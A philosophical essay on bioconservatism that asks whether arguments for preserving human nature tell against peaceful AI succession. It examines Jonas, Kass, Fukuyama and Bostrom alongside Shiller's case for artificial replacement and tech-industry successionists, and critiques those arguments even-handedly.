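# Bioconservative arguments that human nature itself is worth preserving

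## What the dispute is about

Bioconservatism is the view that people should not use technology to radically alter or replace human nature, because something valuable about being human would be lost. It developed in the second half of the twentieth century in response to cloning and genetic engineering. Its opponents, who would mostly leave people free to use such technologies, are called bioliberals or transhumanists. Artificial intelligence has since raised the possibility of AI succession, in which artificial minds replace humanity as the main or only intelligent life originating on Earth. Whether the bioconservative case also applies to AI succession depends on what bioconservatives think is valuable about being human.

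Imagine two futures a thousand years from now with the same knowledge, kindness, art and amount of happiness. In one, biological humans are born helpless, depend on one another, fall ill, bury their parents and die. In the other, no humans are left, and the inhabitants are value-sharing successors, meaning artificial minds that are conscious and hold the values we hold. Humans died out because the last generations had fewer and fewer children and then none, not because anyone killed them. Is there any reason to prefer the human future?

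The example assumes away the usual objections to handing the world to machines, which are that they might feel nothing, care about nothing we care about, or take over by massacre. In any of those cases, almost everyone would prefer the human future, and nobody would need a theory of human nature to explain why. Someone might still doubt that the two futures could really match, because much human art is about dying and kindness may be different among creatures who can't starve. That doubt is already a kind of bioconservative argument, since it implies that some goods depend on having a human body.

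One answer is that the two futures are equally good, because humans matter only as carriers of valuable things such as reason, love and happiness, and it makes no difference who carries them. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo (2020), in *El transhumanismo o el fin de las esencias*, quotes a short statement of this view by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist: "The important thing is not to be human but to be humane." Bostrom's list of humane traits includes compassion, curiosity, a sense of humour and the wish to be a better person. In this sense, Hitler lacked humanity even though he was human, and a cyborg might have it.

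The rival answer is that being human is valuable in itself. On this view, the successors' future lacks something valuable even though it has everything on Bostrom's list.

Part of the disagreement between the two camps is over the meaning of "human". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) distinguishes a biological sense, which covers members of the species *Homo sapiens*, from a moral sense, which covers anyone who belongs to the moral community and deserves respect. Writers who call a technology dehumanizing often shift between the two. In the successors' future, everyone is human in the moral sense but no one is in the biological sense, so anyone who calls that future dehumanizing has to choose which sense the objection relies on.

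### The main terms

Human nature, in this debate, means the traits typical of human beings as a biological species, including their bodies, emotions, dependence on one another and mortality. *What is Bioconservatism?* (Suuronen, 2024) discusses the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's definition, which also requires that the traits arise from genes and not from surroundings. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo uses height to explain the statistical sense of "typical". There is no one normal height, but human heights fall along a curve with a recognisable middle and spread, and the curve for chimpanzees is different. A very tall woman is still part of the human curve, so she is not a counterexample to it. Critics doubt that people can learn what to value from such a curve.

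Enhancement is the use of technology to raise a human capacity rather than to treat an illness. An operation to strengthen a cyclist's ankle is treatment if it follows an injury, but enhancement if the ankle is healthy and the goal is to win races. Vaccines are harder to classify because they prevent disease by raising the body's resistance, sometimes above its normal level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers in this field write almost entirely about biomedical changes to bodies and brains, although music lessons and eyeglasses improve people too.

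A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, whose capacities are far outside the human range. No examples exist, so we can only imagine them by exaggerating familiar people, such as a grandmother who at three hundred still plays tennis and remembers every book she has read. The word also covers a rather different case, an artificial mind built from scratch, which was never human. The philosopher Émile Torres emphasizes this difference in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), noting that many enthusiasts for a posthuman future reject rule by separate machines and want to become the posthumans themselves.

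Philosophers call a thing's value intrinsic when it depends only on the thing's own properties and not on its relations to anything else. The pleasure of a hot bath is a plausible example, because two baths that feel exactly alike are equally pleasant regardless of where they happen or who ran the water.

Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, not merely as a means to something else. Philosophers long treated this as the same idea as intrinsic value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, argue that final value is wider, because we value some things for their own sake on account of their relations to other things or people. We value an original painting as the one the artist touched, and a perfect copy does not replace it. A dress may be precious because Princess Diana owned it. One might object that the dress is only a means to feeling connected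 with her. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the wish for a connection may help cause an admirer to value the dress without making the admirer value it only as something useful.

Human life might have final value, or matter for its own sake, partly because of its history and its connection to us, as the painting does. A successor with all our inner qualities would still lack that history. A bioconservative who argues this way doesn't have to show that flesh, ageing or birth is itself a property that gives life final value, as they would if only a thing's own properties could do so. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar argument when he defended keeping existing valuable things even against better substitutes.

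Neither route requires value to exist independently of human attitudes. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguish the features for which we value a thing from whatever makes those features count. In their chess example, whether a move is legal depends on the position on the board, though the rule that makes it legal is a human convention. Similarly, human attitudes might be the source of human life's value without being what we value about it. So the common reply that humans only care about humanity because they are human does little to settle the dispute.

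### From cloning to artificial successors

The idea that bioconservatives oppose is older than their movement. In a 1957 essay called "Transhumanism", Suuronen recounts, the biologist Julian Huxley described the human being as "managing director of the biggest business of all", evolution. Suuronen finds an early response in the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who worried in the same decade about a future man made by scientists rather than given by nature.

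The public argument began with a proposal to clone people. According to the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg asked in 1966 why people should not copy a superior individual, once they had found one, and avoid the genetic lottery of sexual reproduction. He thought it would be interesting to see whether a second Einstein outdid the first. The theologian Paul Ramsey replied in 1970 that cloning would be an experiment on the child-to-be, turn parenthood into manufacture and bring about "the abolition of man's embodied personhood". Leon Kass, a biologist and ethicist who became the best-known bioconservative in America, published his own warning in 1972. The ethicist Joseph Fletcher defended cloning in 1974, arguing that it avoids genetic disease and lets sterile people have children, and that the only real moral question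 was when and why to do it.

In a lecture of September 1972, *Technology and Responsibility*, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that all earlier ethics had taken the human condition as fixed. Moralists told people how to treat one another and never had to ask whether people should exist, or what they should be like. Jonas named three parts of the human condition that technology had made a matter of choice, or soon would: the length of life, the control of behaviour through drugs and electrodes, and the genetic make-up of future people. He replaced Kant's test for individual conduct with an imperative for whole societies, that their actions must allow for "the permanence of genuine human life". The Personalist Project's *Cloning and the right to ignorance* summarises a narrower argument he made against cloning in 1974, that people need to believe their future is open and largely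 up to them, and that cloning violates the clone's right not to know too much about their own future.

Interest then faded, partly because the technology seemed so far off. In 1978, after a science writer falsely claimed to have helped clone a millionaire, James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, said that no one alive would see a man cloned and that he could not predict when anyone would clone even a mouse. Dolly the sheep was born eighteen years later. Her makers reconstructed 277 embryos, implanted 29 and got one living lamb, and results like these gave nearly everyone a reason to oppose trying the same with children. President Clinton's bioethics commission based its 1997 recommendation on the safety risk, proposing a ban of three to five years followed by a review. Bioconservatives wanted an objection that would still hold if cloning became safe.

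They soon gained an official platform, the President's Council on Bioethics. President George W. Bush created it on 28 November 2001, according to its report *Reproduction and Responsibility* (2004), and Kass became its chairman. In July 2002 its members unanimously recommended a ban on cloning to produce children. They split on cloning embryos for research, and the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* reports a 10 to 7 vote for a four-year moratorium. The movement's central books are still Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's *The Future of Human Nature*, both published around that time, and the political philosopher Michael Sandel's later *The Case Against Perfection*.

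Bioconservatism has supporters on the political left as well as the right, which surprises people who think of it as a right-wing position. Kass and Fukuyama can reasonably be placed on the right, but Habermas was for decades the leading thinker of the German democratic left, and Cohen was a socialist. When asked about this in 2011, Habermas found it inconceivable that he could be politically conservative but said he would "happily" accept the label of bioconservative. Suuronen concludes that there are two kinds of bioconservatism, one represented by Fukuyama, who defends a biological human nature as the foundation of rights. Habermas represents the other. Like Arendt before him, he defends the conditions under which people can meet as free and equal and direct their own lives, without claiming that there is a fixed human essence.

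Many traditional conservatives have a low opinion of human nature. In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, the philosophers Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu point out that those who think people are incurably selfish and fallible will oppose enhancement for a different reason, because they expect such people to botch it. This worry is sensible, but it doesn't help with the two futures, where nobody has botched anything, and it should be kept separate from the claim that human nature is worth having. Bioliberals have not always taken that claim seriously enough to separate the two. In *Enhancing Conservatism* (2016), Roache and Savulescu try to improve the discussion, and they blame its lack of progress partly on bioliberals' dismissive attitude to conservative values.

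*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes a mid-2020s newspaper interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes and described the radical bodily transformation he hoped for. Others go further and embrace successionism, the view that it would be good or acceptable for AI to succeed humanity if the successors were good enough.

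### From altering humans to replacing them

Nearly all the classic bioconservative arguments concern changes to human beings, and some depend on the change wronging a human being. Jonas's clone has a grievance, and so does the child in Habermas's best-known argument, who can never relate to her parents quite as an equal because they chose her genes. Kass warned that trying to turn a man into more than a man might degrade him, as turning him into a cockroach would. In the peaceful succession imagined above, no one clones or redesigns a human child, and the last humans are as human as anyone ever was, but they have no descendants.

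An argument against enhancement therefore needs a further step before it counts against AI succession, and sometimes that step fails. Three tests, which can be called the replacement test, the sharing test and the weight test, show whether it succeeds. Jonas's imperative is a good case to try them on because the result differs from test to test.

An argument passes the replacement test if it still applies when artificial beings take the place of humans and no human is altered. Jonas's argument clearly passes. In another formulation, he forbids us to compromise the conditions for "an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth", and a world of successors who share our values would contain no humanity in the biological sense. His duty is to ensure that people continue to exist, even if replacing them harms no one.

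The sharing test is whether an artificial being could also have the valued feature. If it could, the argument is a reason to build successors carefully, but not to prefer humans to them. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) uses this reasoning against appeals to human dignity. Dignity can mean a moral status that demands respect or excellence of character, and Bostrom sees no obstacle to a posthuman having either. He would extend moral recognition to all who need it, "flesh or silicon". Jonas's lecture can be read both ways on this test. He wants the world to contain "a mankind worthy of the human name", which seems to require humans. But he also explains the duty to ensure this as one of securing a "foothold for a moral universe in the physical world", meaning beings who can have obligations. Successors who shared our values would be such beings, so if the foothold is all that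 matters, they would fulfil the duty as well as our grandchildren would.

The remaining test is weight, or how much the reason counts against other reasons. Jonas claims enormous weight for his. He says humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness were permanently to outweigh happiness. He offers little support for so strong a claim. He concedes that there is no contradiction in willing the end of humanity, says that the duty to prevent it can only have a metaphysical basis, and admits near the end of the lecture that he does not have one.

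Even a genuine reason to preserve humanity may be weak. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu are among the few writers on enhancement who explicitly discuss replacement, and they think loyalty to humanity can justify declining to replace ourselves with superior posthumans. Part of their case is that a being who never comes into existence is not harmed, so this loyalty does not have to justify hurting anyone. If the human and posthuman futures had equal knowledge, kindness, art and happiness, even a slight preference for human life would be enough to decide between them. A stronger preference would be needed to reject successors who were happier or far more numerous than we are, and those are the successors that defenders of replacement, such as the philosopher Derek Shiller, usually have in mind.

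## The case for letting better artificial beings replace us

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) recommends that humanity arrange its own extinction. It starts from the ordinary thought that if we could make life much better for those who come after us, with little sacrifice on our part, it seems we should.

One of Shiller's two assumptions is that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way they choose. Such minds could fall in love, enjoy a theorem and write novels full of self-doubt. Shiller admits that the controversial part is whether they could be conscious, and he only sketches a defence of the claim that they could. If engineers can copy what neurons do, and neurons control our actions, then engineers could build creatures that act just as we do. We already infer from similar behaviour and similar mental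 processes that other animals have experiences like ours, and he thinks we could infer the same about machines.

He also assumes it would be comparatively easy to leave our vices out. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. So we have inherited joint pain and failing memories, along with cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy. A designer starting afresh would not need to copy them.

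### From not harming the future to improving it

The rest of the argument depends on two principles. Under the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, we should not improve our own well-being if future generations would lose far more than we gain. Under the Future Beneficence Principle, we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations where we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice. Both apply even when our choice changes who will exist.

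That last condition responds to the non-identity problem. A country's policy of burning coal freely for a century affects who meets whom and when they have children, so almost everyone alive there in 2200 owes their existence to it. If their lives are worth living despite the floods it causes, the policy did not make them worse off. Most people still think the policy is wrong. Shiller agrees, but he doesn't commit to an explanation of why.

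Shiller then considers whether someone could accept the duty not to harm the future but reject the duty to benefit it. They might argue that wrecking the climate is doing something bad, while declining to build a utopia only allows people to be less happy than they might have been. Shiller is suspicious of this distinction between doing and allowing. He thinks its appeal comes from the distinction between intending a result and merely foreseeing it, and neither of his principles mentions intentions.

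Shiller also argues against the view that it is wrong to lower well-being but permissible not to raise it. Different policies bring different people into existence, he argues, so there is nobody in particular in the far future whose well-being we could lower. We can only choose between a future with more well-being and one with less. If it is wrong to choose the worse future, he says, we should expect an equal duty to choose the better one.

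This is Shiller's best argument, but he discusses a way around it in a footnote. One might say that history is already on a certain course, and that we must not make the future worse than it would be on that course but need not make it better. Shiller replies that it is hard to identify any such course when the future depends so heavily on what we choose. The course seems easier to identify for replacement than for most policies, since people will presumably go on having human children unless someone makes a deliberate effort to stop them. But the default could change, which is a problem for bioconservatives. If artificial minds were already taking over and living better lives than ours, a rule against making the future worse than it would be on its present course would forbid us to interfere.

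Shiller's other argument is that benefits to future people must have some moral weight. Almost every large policy will help future people in some ways and harm them in others, and if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything. But the benefits might count only as compensation for the harms. The expected joys of a child's life can make up for its expected pains, and so make it permissible to have the child, without giving anyone a duty to have one. Someone who thinks benefits to future people work this way can accept Nonmaleficence and reject Beneficence.

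Shiller could reply that he is comparing two kinds of children, not having children with having none. He draws on the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which prospective parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. For example, if a couple in fertility treatment has several embryos and one carries a gene for a painful disease, they should implant another. Shiller extends this reasoning to artificial offspring, arguing that we should have them instead of biological ones if their lives would be better. He thinks it irrelevant that they "do not emerge directly from our genitals". He prefers his own principle to Savulescu's mainly because his counts the benefits to every later generation as well as to the next one.

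The comparison with choosing an embryo is weaker than it looks, because the couple will have a child of their own whichever embryo they pick. Procreative beneficence does not require them to take a stranger's baby instead because it has a happier temperament. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether an artificial mind is one of the children we could have or more like the stranger's baby. Savulescu himself need not accept Shiller's conclusion, since he, Pugh and Kahane think loyalty to humanity can justify declining to replace ourselves.

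### The Artificial Replacement Thesis

In the last step of his argument, Shiller points out that land, energy, raw materials and effort are limited, and he expects that what now sustains human beings could do more good by sustaining artificial creatures. His Artificial Replacement Thesis is that once we can design creatures who have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to these creatures.

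He imagines a gentle replacement, in which humans would disappear because they had artificial children instead of human ones, or because each generation was much smaller than the one before. He does not defend forcing the change on living people or ask anyone to commit suicide. He says the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty. People may have a right to human children if they want them, and he claims only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing" to do.

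The argument also depends on this gentleness, because the Beneficence Principle applies only if we would lose comparatively little. Shiller judges that loss mainly by whether the last generations could live in comfort. Many people would count the end of humanity itself as a great loss, however comfortable it was. Shiller calls this attachment understandable but compares it to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. If the attachment is reasonable, the loss is not small and his principle no longer supports the thesis.

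One objection is that imperfection makes our lives better. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections were good for them. Others would rather cure human defects than replace humans. He thinks starting from scratch will probably be easier, because nobody designed our bodies for easy repair, and even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space.

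He concedes most to the objection that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. He argues that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are, and that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. But he allows that a token number of humans could remain in small communities. This concedes more than he suggests. If there is a reason to keep a village of humans, he needs to explain why it doesn't also apply to a city or a billion people, and he says little more than that numbers beyond a token are unlikely to matter.

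In another footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures. He sees one advantage in ending the suffering of wild animals. Readers who find this proposal absurd may suspect that one of his premises is false. He expects this reaction and accepts that some will take the whole paper as a reason to reject its assumptions.

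Opponents of Shiller's argument can deny that we could ever make artificial minds or know that we had made them, deny that we owe much to future generations, or hold that something valuable about humans is irreplaceable. Shiller thinks the doubt about artificial minds is reasonable but risky to rely on, because better science might remove it. He suggests that the irreplaceable thing might be naturalness, meaning that undirected natural forces produced us, but he calls it ad hoc to treat that as a chief virtue. Shiller is looking for a quality that successors would lack, however, and humans might instead be irreplaceable because of their history, as an original painting is.

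### AI as the better carrier of consciousness

Enthusiasts in the technology industry usually base their case for replacement on ideas about consciousness and the universe. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, traces the idea that artificial successors could be a desirable development to the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) and to a 1994 article by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

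Its most active promoter now may be Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes his talk. Faggella suggested that the capacity for experience and moral value, which he calls the flame of consciousness, may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries the flame now, but if AI could carry it much further, and have kinds of bliss and value we cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The alternative, he said, was to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

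Faggella's torch image does not by itself justify replacing humans, because lighting a second torch does not put out the first. If consciousness is precious, that is a reason to create more of it, and humans could go on existing alongside the new minds. To justify human extinction, Faggella would need something like Shiller's point about scarce resources, which is much weaker on the scale of the universe, where leaving one planet to humans would use up almost none of the available resources. The image also assumes that humans matter only for what they carry, which bioconservatives deny.

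Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed, saying that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. According to Vox, the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Their attendance shows interest in the idea, but it's hard to tell how much they supported it, since Carson attended too and Vox could name only the keynote speakers. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said he was fine with humans not surviving, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in some sense. A biologist at the same gathering wanted people to merge with AI instead.

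The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement in 2022. He calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's tendency to produce increasingly intelligent systems, and thinks people should help by developing AI as fast as possible. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". This is a poor argument for succession. Even if the universe tends to produce more intelligence, it doesn't follow that more intelligence is good or that we should speed up the process, just as the universe's tendency towards disorder doesn't give us a reason to increase disorder.

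Vox says several leading figures in technology support e/acc, but some of its evidence is weak. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, only posted to Verdon that "you cannot outaccelerate me", which reads more like a joke than a view about human extinction.

The best-known exchange on the subject is a quarrel between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. The physicist Max Tegmark writes in his book *Life 3.0* that Page at times accused Musk of being "speciesist", or treating some forms of life as inferior "just because they were silicon-based rather than carbon-based" (quoted in The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI digital god*).

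Musk's own accounts go further. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk, testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, dated the conversation to 2015 and said that OpenAI existed because of the insult. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes testimony in which he recalled asking what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replying that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk, who was suing OpenAI over its founding mission, is the only source for the remark about extinction. Tegmark's account supports only the accusation of speciesism.

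At least as Tegmark reports the accusation, Page confuses wanting humans to continue with treating silicon minds as inferior. A woman can hope for grandchildren without thinking her neighbours are inferior, and she would still object if they proposed to replace her family. Musk could have granted digital minds full moral standing and still wanted humans in the future. Speciesism is an unjustified preference for one's own species, so Page would also have to show that wanting humans to continue is unjustified.

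Musk's position has become less clear. In August 2014, as Arena's *The Silicon Man* records, he posted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines, and that Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to be describing a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) was more cautious, noting that Musk had recast his old warning as a possible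 success but still talked about the risks of AI.

An interview that *Tablet* magazine released on 1 December, which appears in Chinese as Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), lends support to the cautious reading. Musk predicts that digital intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but says that humans should not step aside. He argues that we don't yet know how robust digital minds are, and that humans are adaptable enough to serve as a backstop. His favourite picture of the future is the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where friendly superintelligent machines look after human beings. So Musk is not endorsing replacement, but his backstop argument would no longer apply if digital minds proved robust.

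### Successors as insurance against extinction

A more cautious case for successors begins with the value of human beings. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity as a whole has "absolute intrinsic value" and that the universe would be poorer without it. They draw on Guy Kahane's argument that a thing's importance depends on how much it contributes to all the value there is. If there is no valuable life elsewhere, the end of life on Earth might be the end of value. Lavazza and Vilaça therefore want to prevent human extinction, and would turn to successors only if something such as climate change or an incurable virus made extinction likely.

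The successors Lavazza and Vilaça describe are humanoid robots, some of which would imitate particular people. The model for these is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who studies a sick girl so that she can replace her if the girl dies. There would not be enough robots to copy everyone, so someone would have to decide which people and which traits to keep. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting a machine-learning algorithm choose, because people would never agree in time.

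These robots would probably not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça think they would still preserve part of humanity's value, since they could act morally without having moral feelings. The robots might even restart life from chemicals and speed up its evolution towards creatures like us. But Lavazza and Vilaça warn that robots built to be sociable might become aggressive if energy were scarce. This is a reason to doubt Shiller's assumption that we could easily leave our vices out.

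Erler calls the proposal an "insurance policy" and sees some merit in it, since we cannot be sure of preventing every catastrophe. But the effort might do more good if spent on prevention. The policy also works badly against a hostile superintelligent AI, one of the main dangers, because such an AI could interfere with the successors as well as kill the humans. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors might be able to resist it. Erler points out that friendly AI strong enough to protect the successors should also be strong enough to protect us, in which case we would not need the insurance.

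His more serious objection is that a world without consciousness may not be worth insuring. He thinks few of us would want extra years of life as sleepwalkers, unaware of anything, even if we became brilliant pianists or finished our novels in that time. He therefore suggests treating the proposal as a case for developing conscious AI.

That repair brings Lavazza and Vilaça much closer to Shiller. They say that humans have absolute value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and a conscious AI could be all three. By the sharing test, they have given no reason to prefer humans to good enough successors, and it is unclear why we should wait for a catastrophe before replacing ourselves. They nearly admit this when they write that if we could reproduce consciousness artificially, we could think about a major project of replacement aimed at a more just and less violent society. They hold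 back because the technology seems out of reach and nobody has the authority to decide. These are good reasons for delay, but they are unrelated to the value of being human.

In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) report Walter Glannon's objections, including the question of whether beings with silicon brains would be categorically different from us. They reply that this is uncertain, and cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 behaved much like randomly sampled people in tests of trust, fairness and cooperation, and on a personality questionnaire. This is weak evidence, because a system that learned from human writing could be expected to answer a questionnaire much as humans do, whether or not it has any experiences.

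Glannon also questions whether we can call the successors better than us. If designers rely on human concepts, the successors may not be much better than humans. If the successors are totally different, human standards do not apply to them, and there is no neutral standpoint from which to rank them against us. Lavazza and Vilaça accept most of this, but point out that humans have made moral progress without one, as when people used the moral ideas they already had to see that slavery was wrong. Shiller could give the same reply to defend his claim that artificial lives would be better than ours, at least as long as the successors are enough like us for our idea of a good life to apply to them.

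## Human nature as the basis of dignity and rights

Francis Fukuyama argues that racism and sexism are wrong because people of every race and both sexes have the same human nature, so anyone who cares about equality should want to keep that nature intact. His argument is a reason to think Shiller gets things backwards in comparing attachment to humanity with a bias in favour of one's own sex or race.

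When Fukuyama made this argument in 2002, he was worried about genetic engineering and gave AI only a few pages. Macmillan's extract from his book *Our Posthuman Future* begins with Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the authorities breed people in castes and keep them healthy, entertained and drugged. Almost no one in the novel misses families, Shakespeare or unrequited love. Pupils who write essays on what is wrong with this world usually answer that its people have stopped being human. Fukuyama agrees, but he thinks it is harder to explain why being human in the old way matters. He wants an explanation that doesn't depend on religion, and his model is Aristotle, who derived right and wrong from what human beings naturally want and need.

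### Fukuyama's argument

Fukuyama defines human nature statistically, by the genetic traits typical of the species, so he needs a line between the normal range and disease. He admits that the line is hard to place, but he thinks that regulators draw it routinely and that nobody who has broken a leg doubts there is a difference.

A statistical definition of human nature cannot explain why people are equal, because people differ on every trait it measures. Fukuyama therefore asks what remains of a person once we take away everything accidental, such as race, sex, culture, wealth and talent. He calls the remainder Factor X. *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama*, by the interviewer Joseph Walker, quotes the book's main description of it. Factor X combines reason, language, moral choice, emotion and consciousness. It is "all of these qualities coming together in a human whole",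 rather than any one of them alone. Every member of the species has genes that allow them to become such a whole.

Basing rights on human nature is vague, but it avoids a familiar problem with basing them on reason alone, which would leave newborn babies with no rights and might give clever adults extra ones. Newborns have the genes for becoming a whole human being, and clever adults have no more of these genes than anyone else.

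The full argument goes roughly like this:

1. All human beings have equal basic rights, however much they differ in strength, intelligence or wealth.
2. Something must justify those rights. Religion cannot do it in politics, because people will not agree about God. Law and custom cannot do it either, because they vary from one society to another and the rights are supposed to be universal.
3. The justification must therefore be the nature that all humans share beneath their differences, which is Factor X.
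4. Factor X depends on a genetic endowment typical of the species.
5. Biotechnology could change that endowment, and would probably change it for some people and not for others.
6. There would then be kinds of people without a shared nature, and nothing would justify equal rights between them.

Fukuyama concludes that governments should steer biotechnology towards treating disease and away from redesigning people. He argues from what humans want and need to what they are owed. For example, he takes the fear of violent death to support a right to life. Critics deny that typical human traits can guide us in this way, but even if they can, the argument has other problems.

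One problem is that Fukuyama makes equality depend heavily on facts. He likes Thomas Jefferson's late remark that most people do not come into the world with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few with boots and spurs to ride them. Fukuyama argues that women and black Americans had no political rights in 1776 because many people believed they lacked the necessary intelligence or character. They gained rights as people came to see that this was false. In *Our Posthuman Future*, a talk about the book, Fukuyama (2002) says the principle of equality rests on "an empirical observation that people around the world are not all that different". He fears that rich parents will buy genetic advantages for their children until the observation is no longer true. Habermas has a related worry about parents and the children they design, but Fukuyama is concerned with whole social classes.

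Yet people already differ considerably. In the same talk, Fukuyama puts the genetic contribution to IQ at 40 to 50 per cent, and he doesn't think that people with lucky genes deserve more rights. In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) argues that our shared essence "dwarfs" differences in skin colour, beauty and even intelligence. If so, it should dwarf many enhancements as well. A girl whose parents paid for twenty extra IQ points would differ from the rest of us no more than many people who were born clever, and she would have no claim to greater rights.

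So enhancement threatens Factor X only if it takes people well outside the human range or changes something more basic than a talent, such as the ability to love or feel fear. Artificial minds might differ from us in both ways.

### Kass on a characteristically human life

A 2005 report by the President's Council on Bioethics, discussed in The New Atlantis' *Human Dignity and Public Bioethics*, calls dignity as moral status a "floor" and dignity as excellence a "height". The floor is a level of respect and care below which our treatment of any human being should never fall. Fukuyama is mainly concerned with the floor.

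In *Defending Human Dignity*, Kass (2008) defends both the dignity that all humans share and the dignity of living well, and is more original on the second. One of his examples is the marching song of the First Arkansas, a Civil War regiment of former slaves who sang that they were done with hoeing cotton. He contrasts this with the film *The Blue Angel*, in which a strict schoolmaster marries a nightclub singer and ends up crowing like a rooster on stage while someone cracks eggs on his head. No one has violated the schoolmaster's rights, and he brought his misery on himself, but almost everyone who watches the scene feels that he has lost something. Kass also finds dignity of this second kind in ordinary activities, such as sewing a dress, bathing a child or consoling the bereaved.

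Leon Kass thinks modern philosophers overlook the body's part in human dignity because they follow Immanuel Kant, who based dignity on personhood, the capacity of any rational being, human or not, to live under a moral law. Kass admires Kant but objects that his theory leaves out the body, and with it most of what happens to us between "zygote in the womb" and "body in the coffin". The theory gives us no reason to object to growing babies in bottles or making people happy with drugs, so long as no one interferes with their rational choices. Nor would it give us a reason to prefer humans to artificial successors, who could be persons in Kant's sense. A bioconservative therefore needs an account of dignity that includes more than personhood.

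Kass has more trouble explaining the basic dignity that all humans share equally. Membership of the human species is not enough, he says, because chimpanzees and kangaroos belong to species too. Humans must be set apart by special powers such as thought, freedom, love, moral judgement and a sense of beauty. But some people have more of these powers than others, and a newborn or a person with severe dementia may have very few, so basing dignity on them starts to imply that some people have more dignity than others.

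His solution is that the higher human powers depend on the lower ones. Nobody can think or love without breathing and digesting, so respect for the godlike part of a person requires respect for the living body that supports it. He takes this from Genesis, which grounds the ban on murder in man's likeness to God, but he says the claim's truth does not rest on biblical authority. The argument explains why we should respect a body that supports those higher powers, but not why we should respect one that no longer does, which is often the condition of the patients who most need a guaranteed minimum of respect.

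Kass's practical argument for equal basic dignity is better. When someone tries to dominate a person because of disability or race, that person's claim to equal dignity puts the burden of proof on the would-be master. He cannot meet it, because no one has the godlike knowledge needed to weigh human souls. This is a good defence against tyrants. But although Kass's speaker adds that he was "born of woman" and is "destined to die", the argument does not depend on either fact, so an artificial mind that objected to being owned could use it too.

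### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom thinks posthumans could have dignity in both senses. He argues that moral status depends on what a being is and can become, not on its ancestry or how it came into existence. Western societies once gave full status only to a few, and later extended it to men without property, women and people who were not white. He thinks they could extend it again to posthumans. Doing so would not have to reduce the status of anyone who already has it, just as men did not lose their dignity when women won the vote.

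Bostrom (2008), in *Dignity and Enhancement*, treats dignity as a form of excellence that comes in degrees and that nonhuman things can have. On this view, a drug that made people less petty or steadier in danger might add to their dignity. Kass would ask whether the people themselves had become better or whether the drug alone explained their behavior. But that question is about altering human beings, and it doesn't obviously apply to artificial minds who were courageous from the start.

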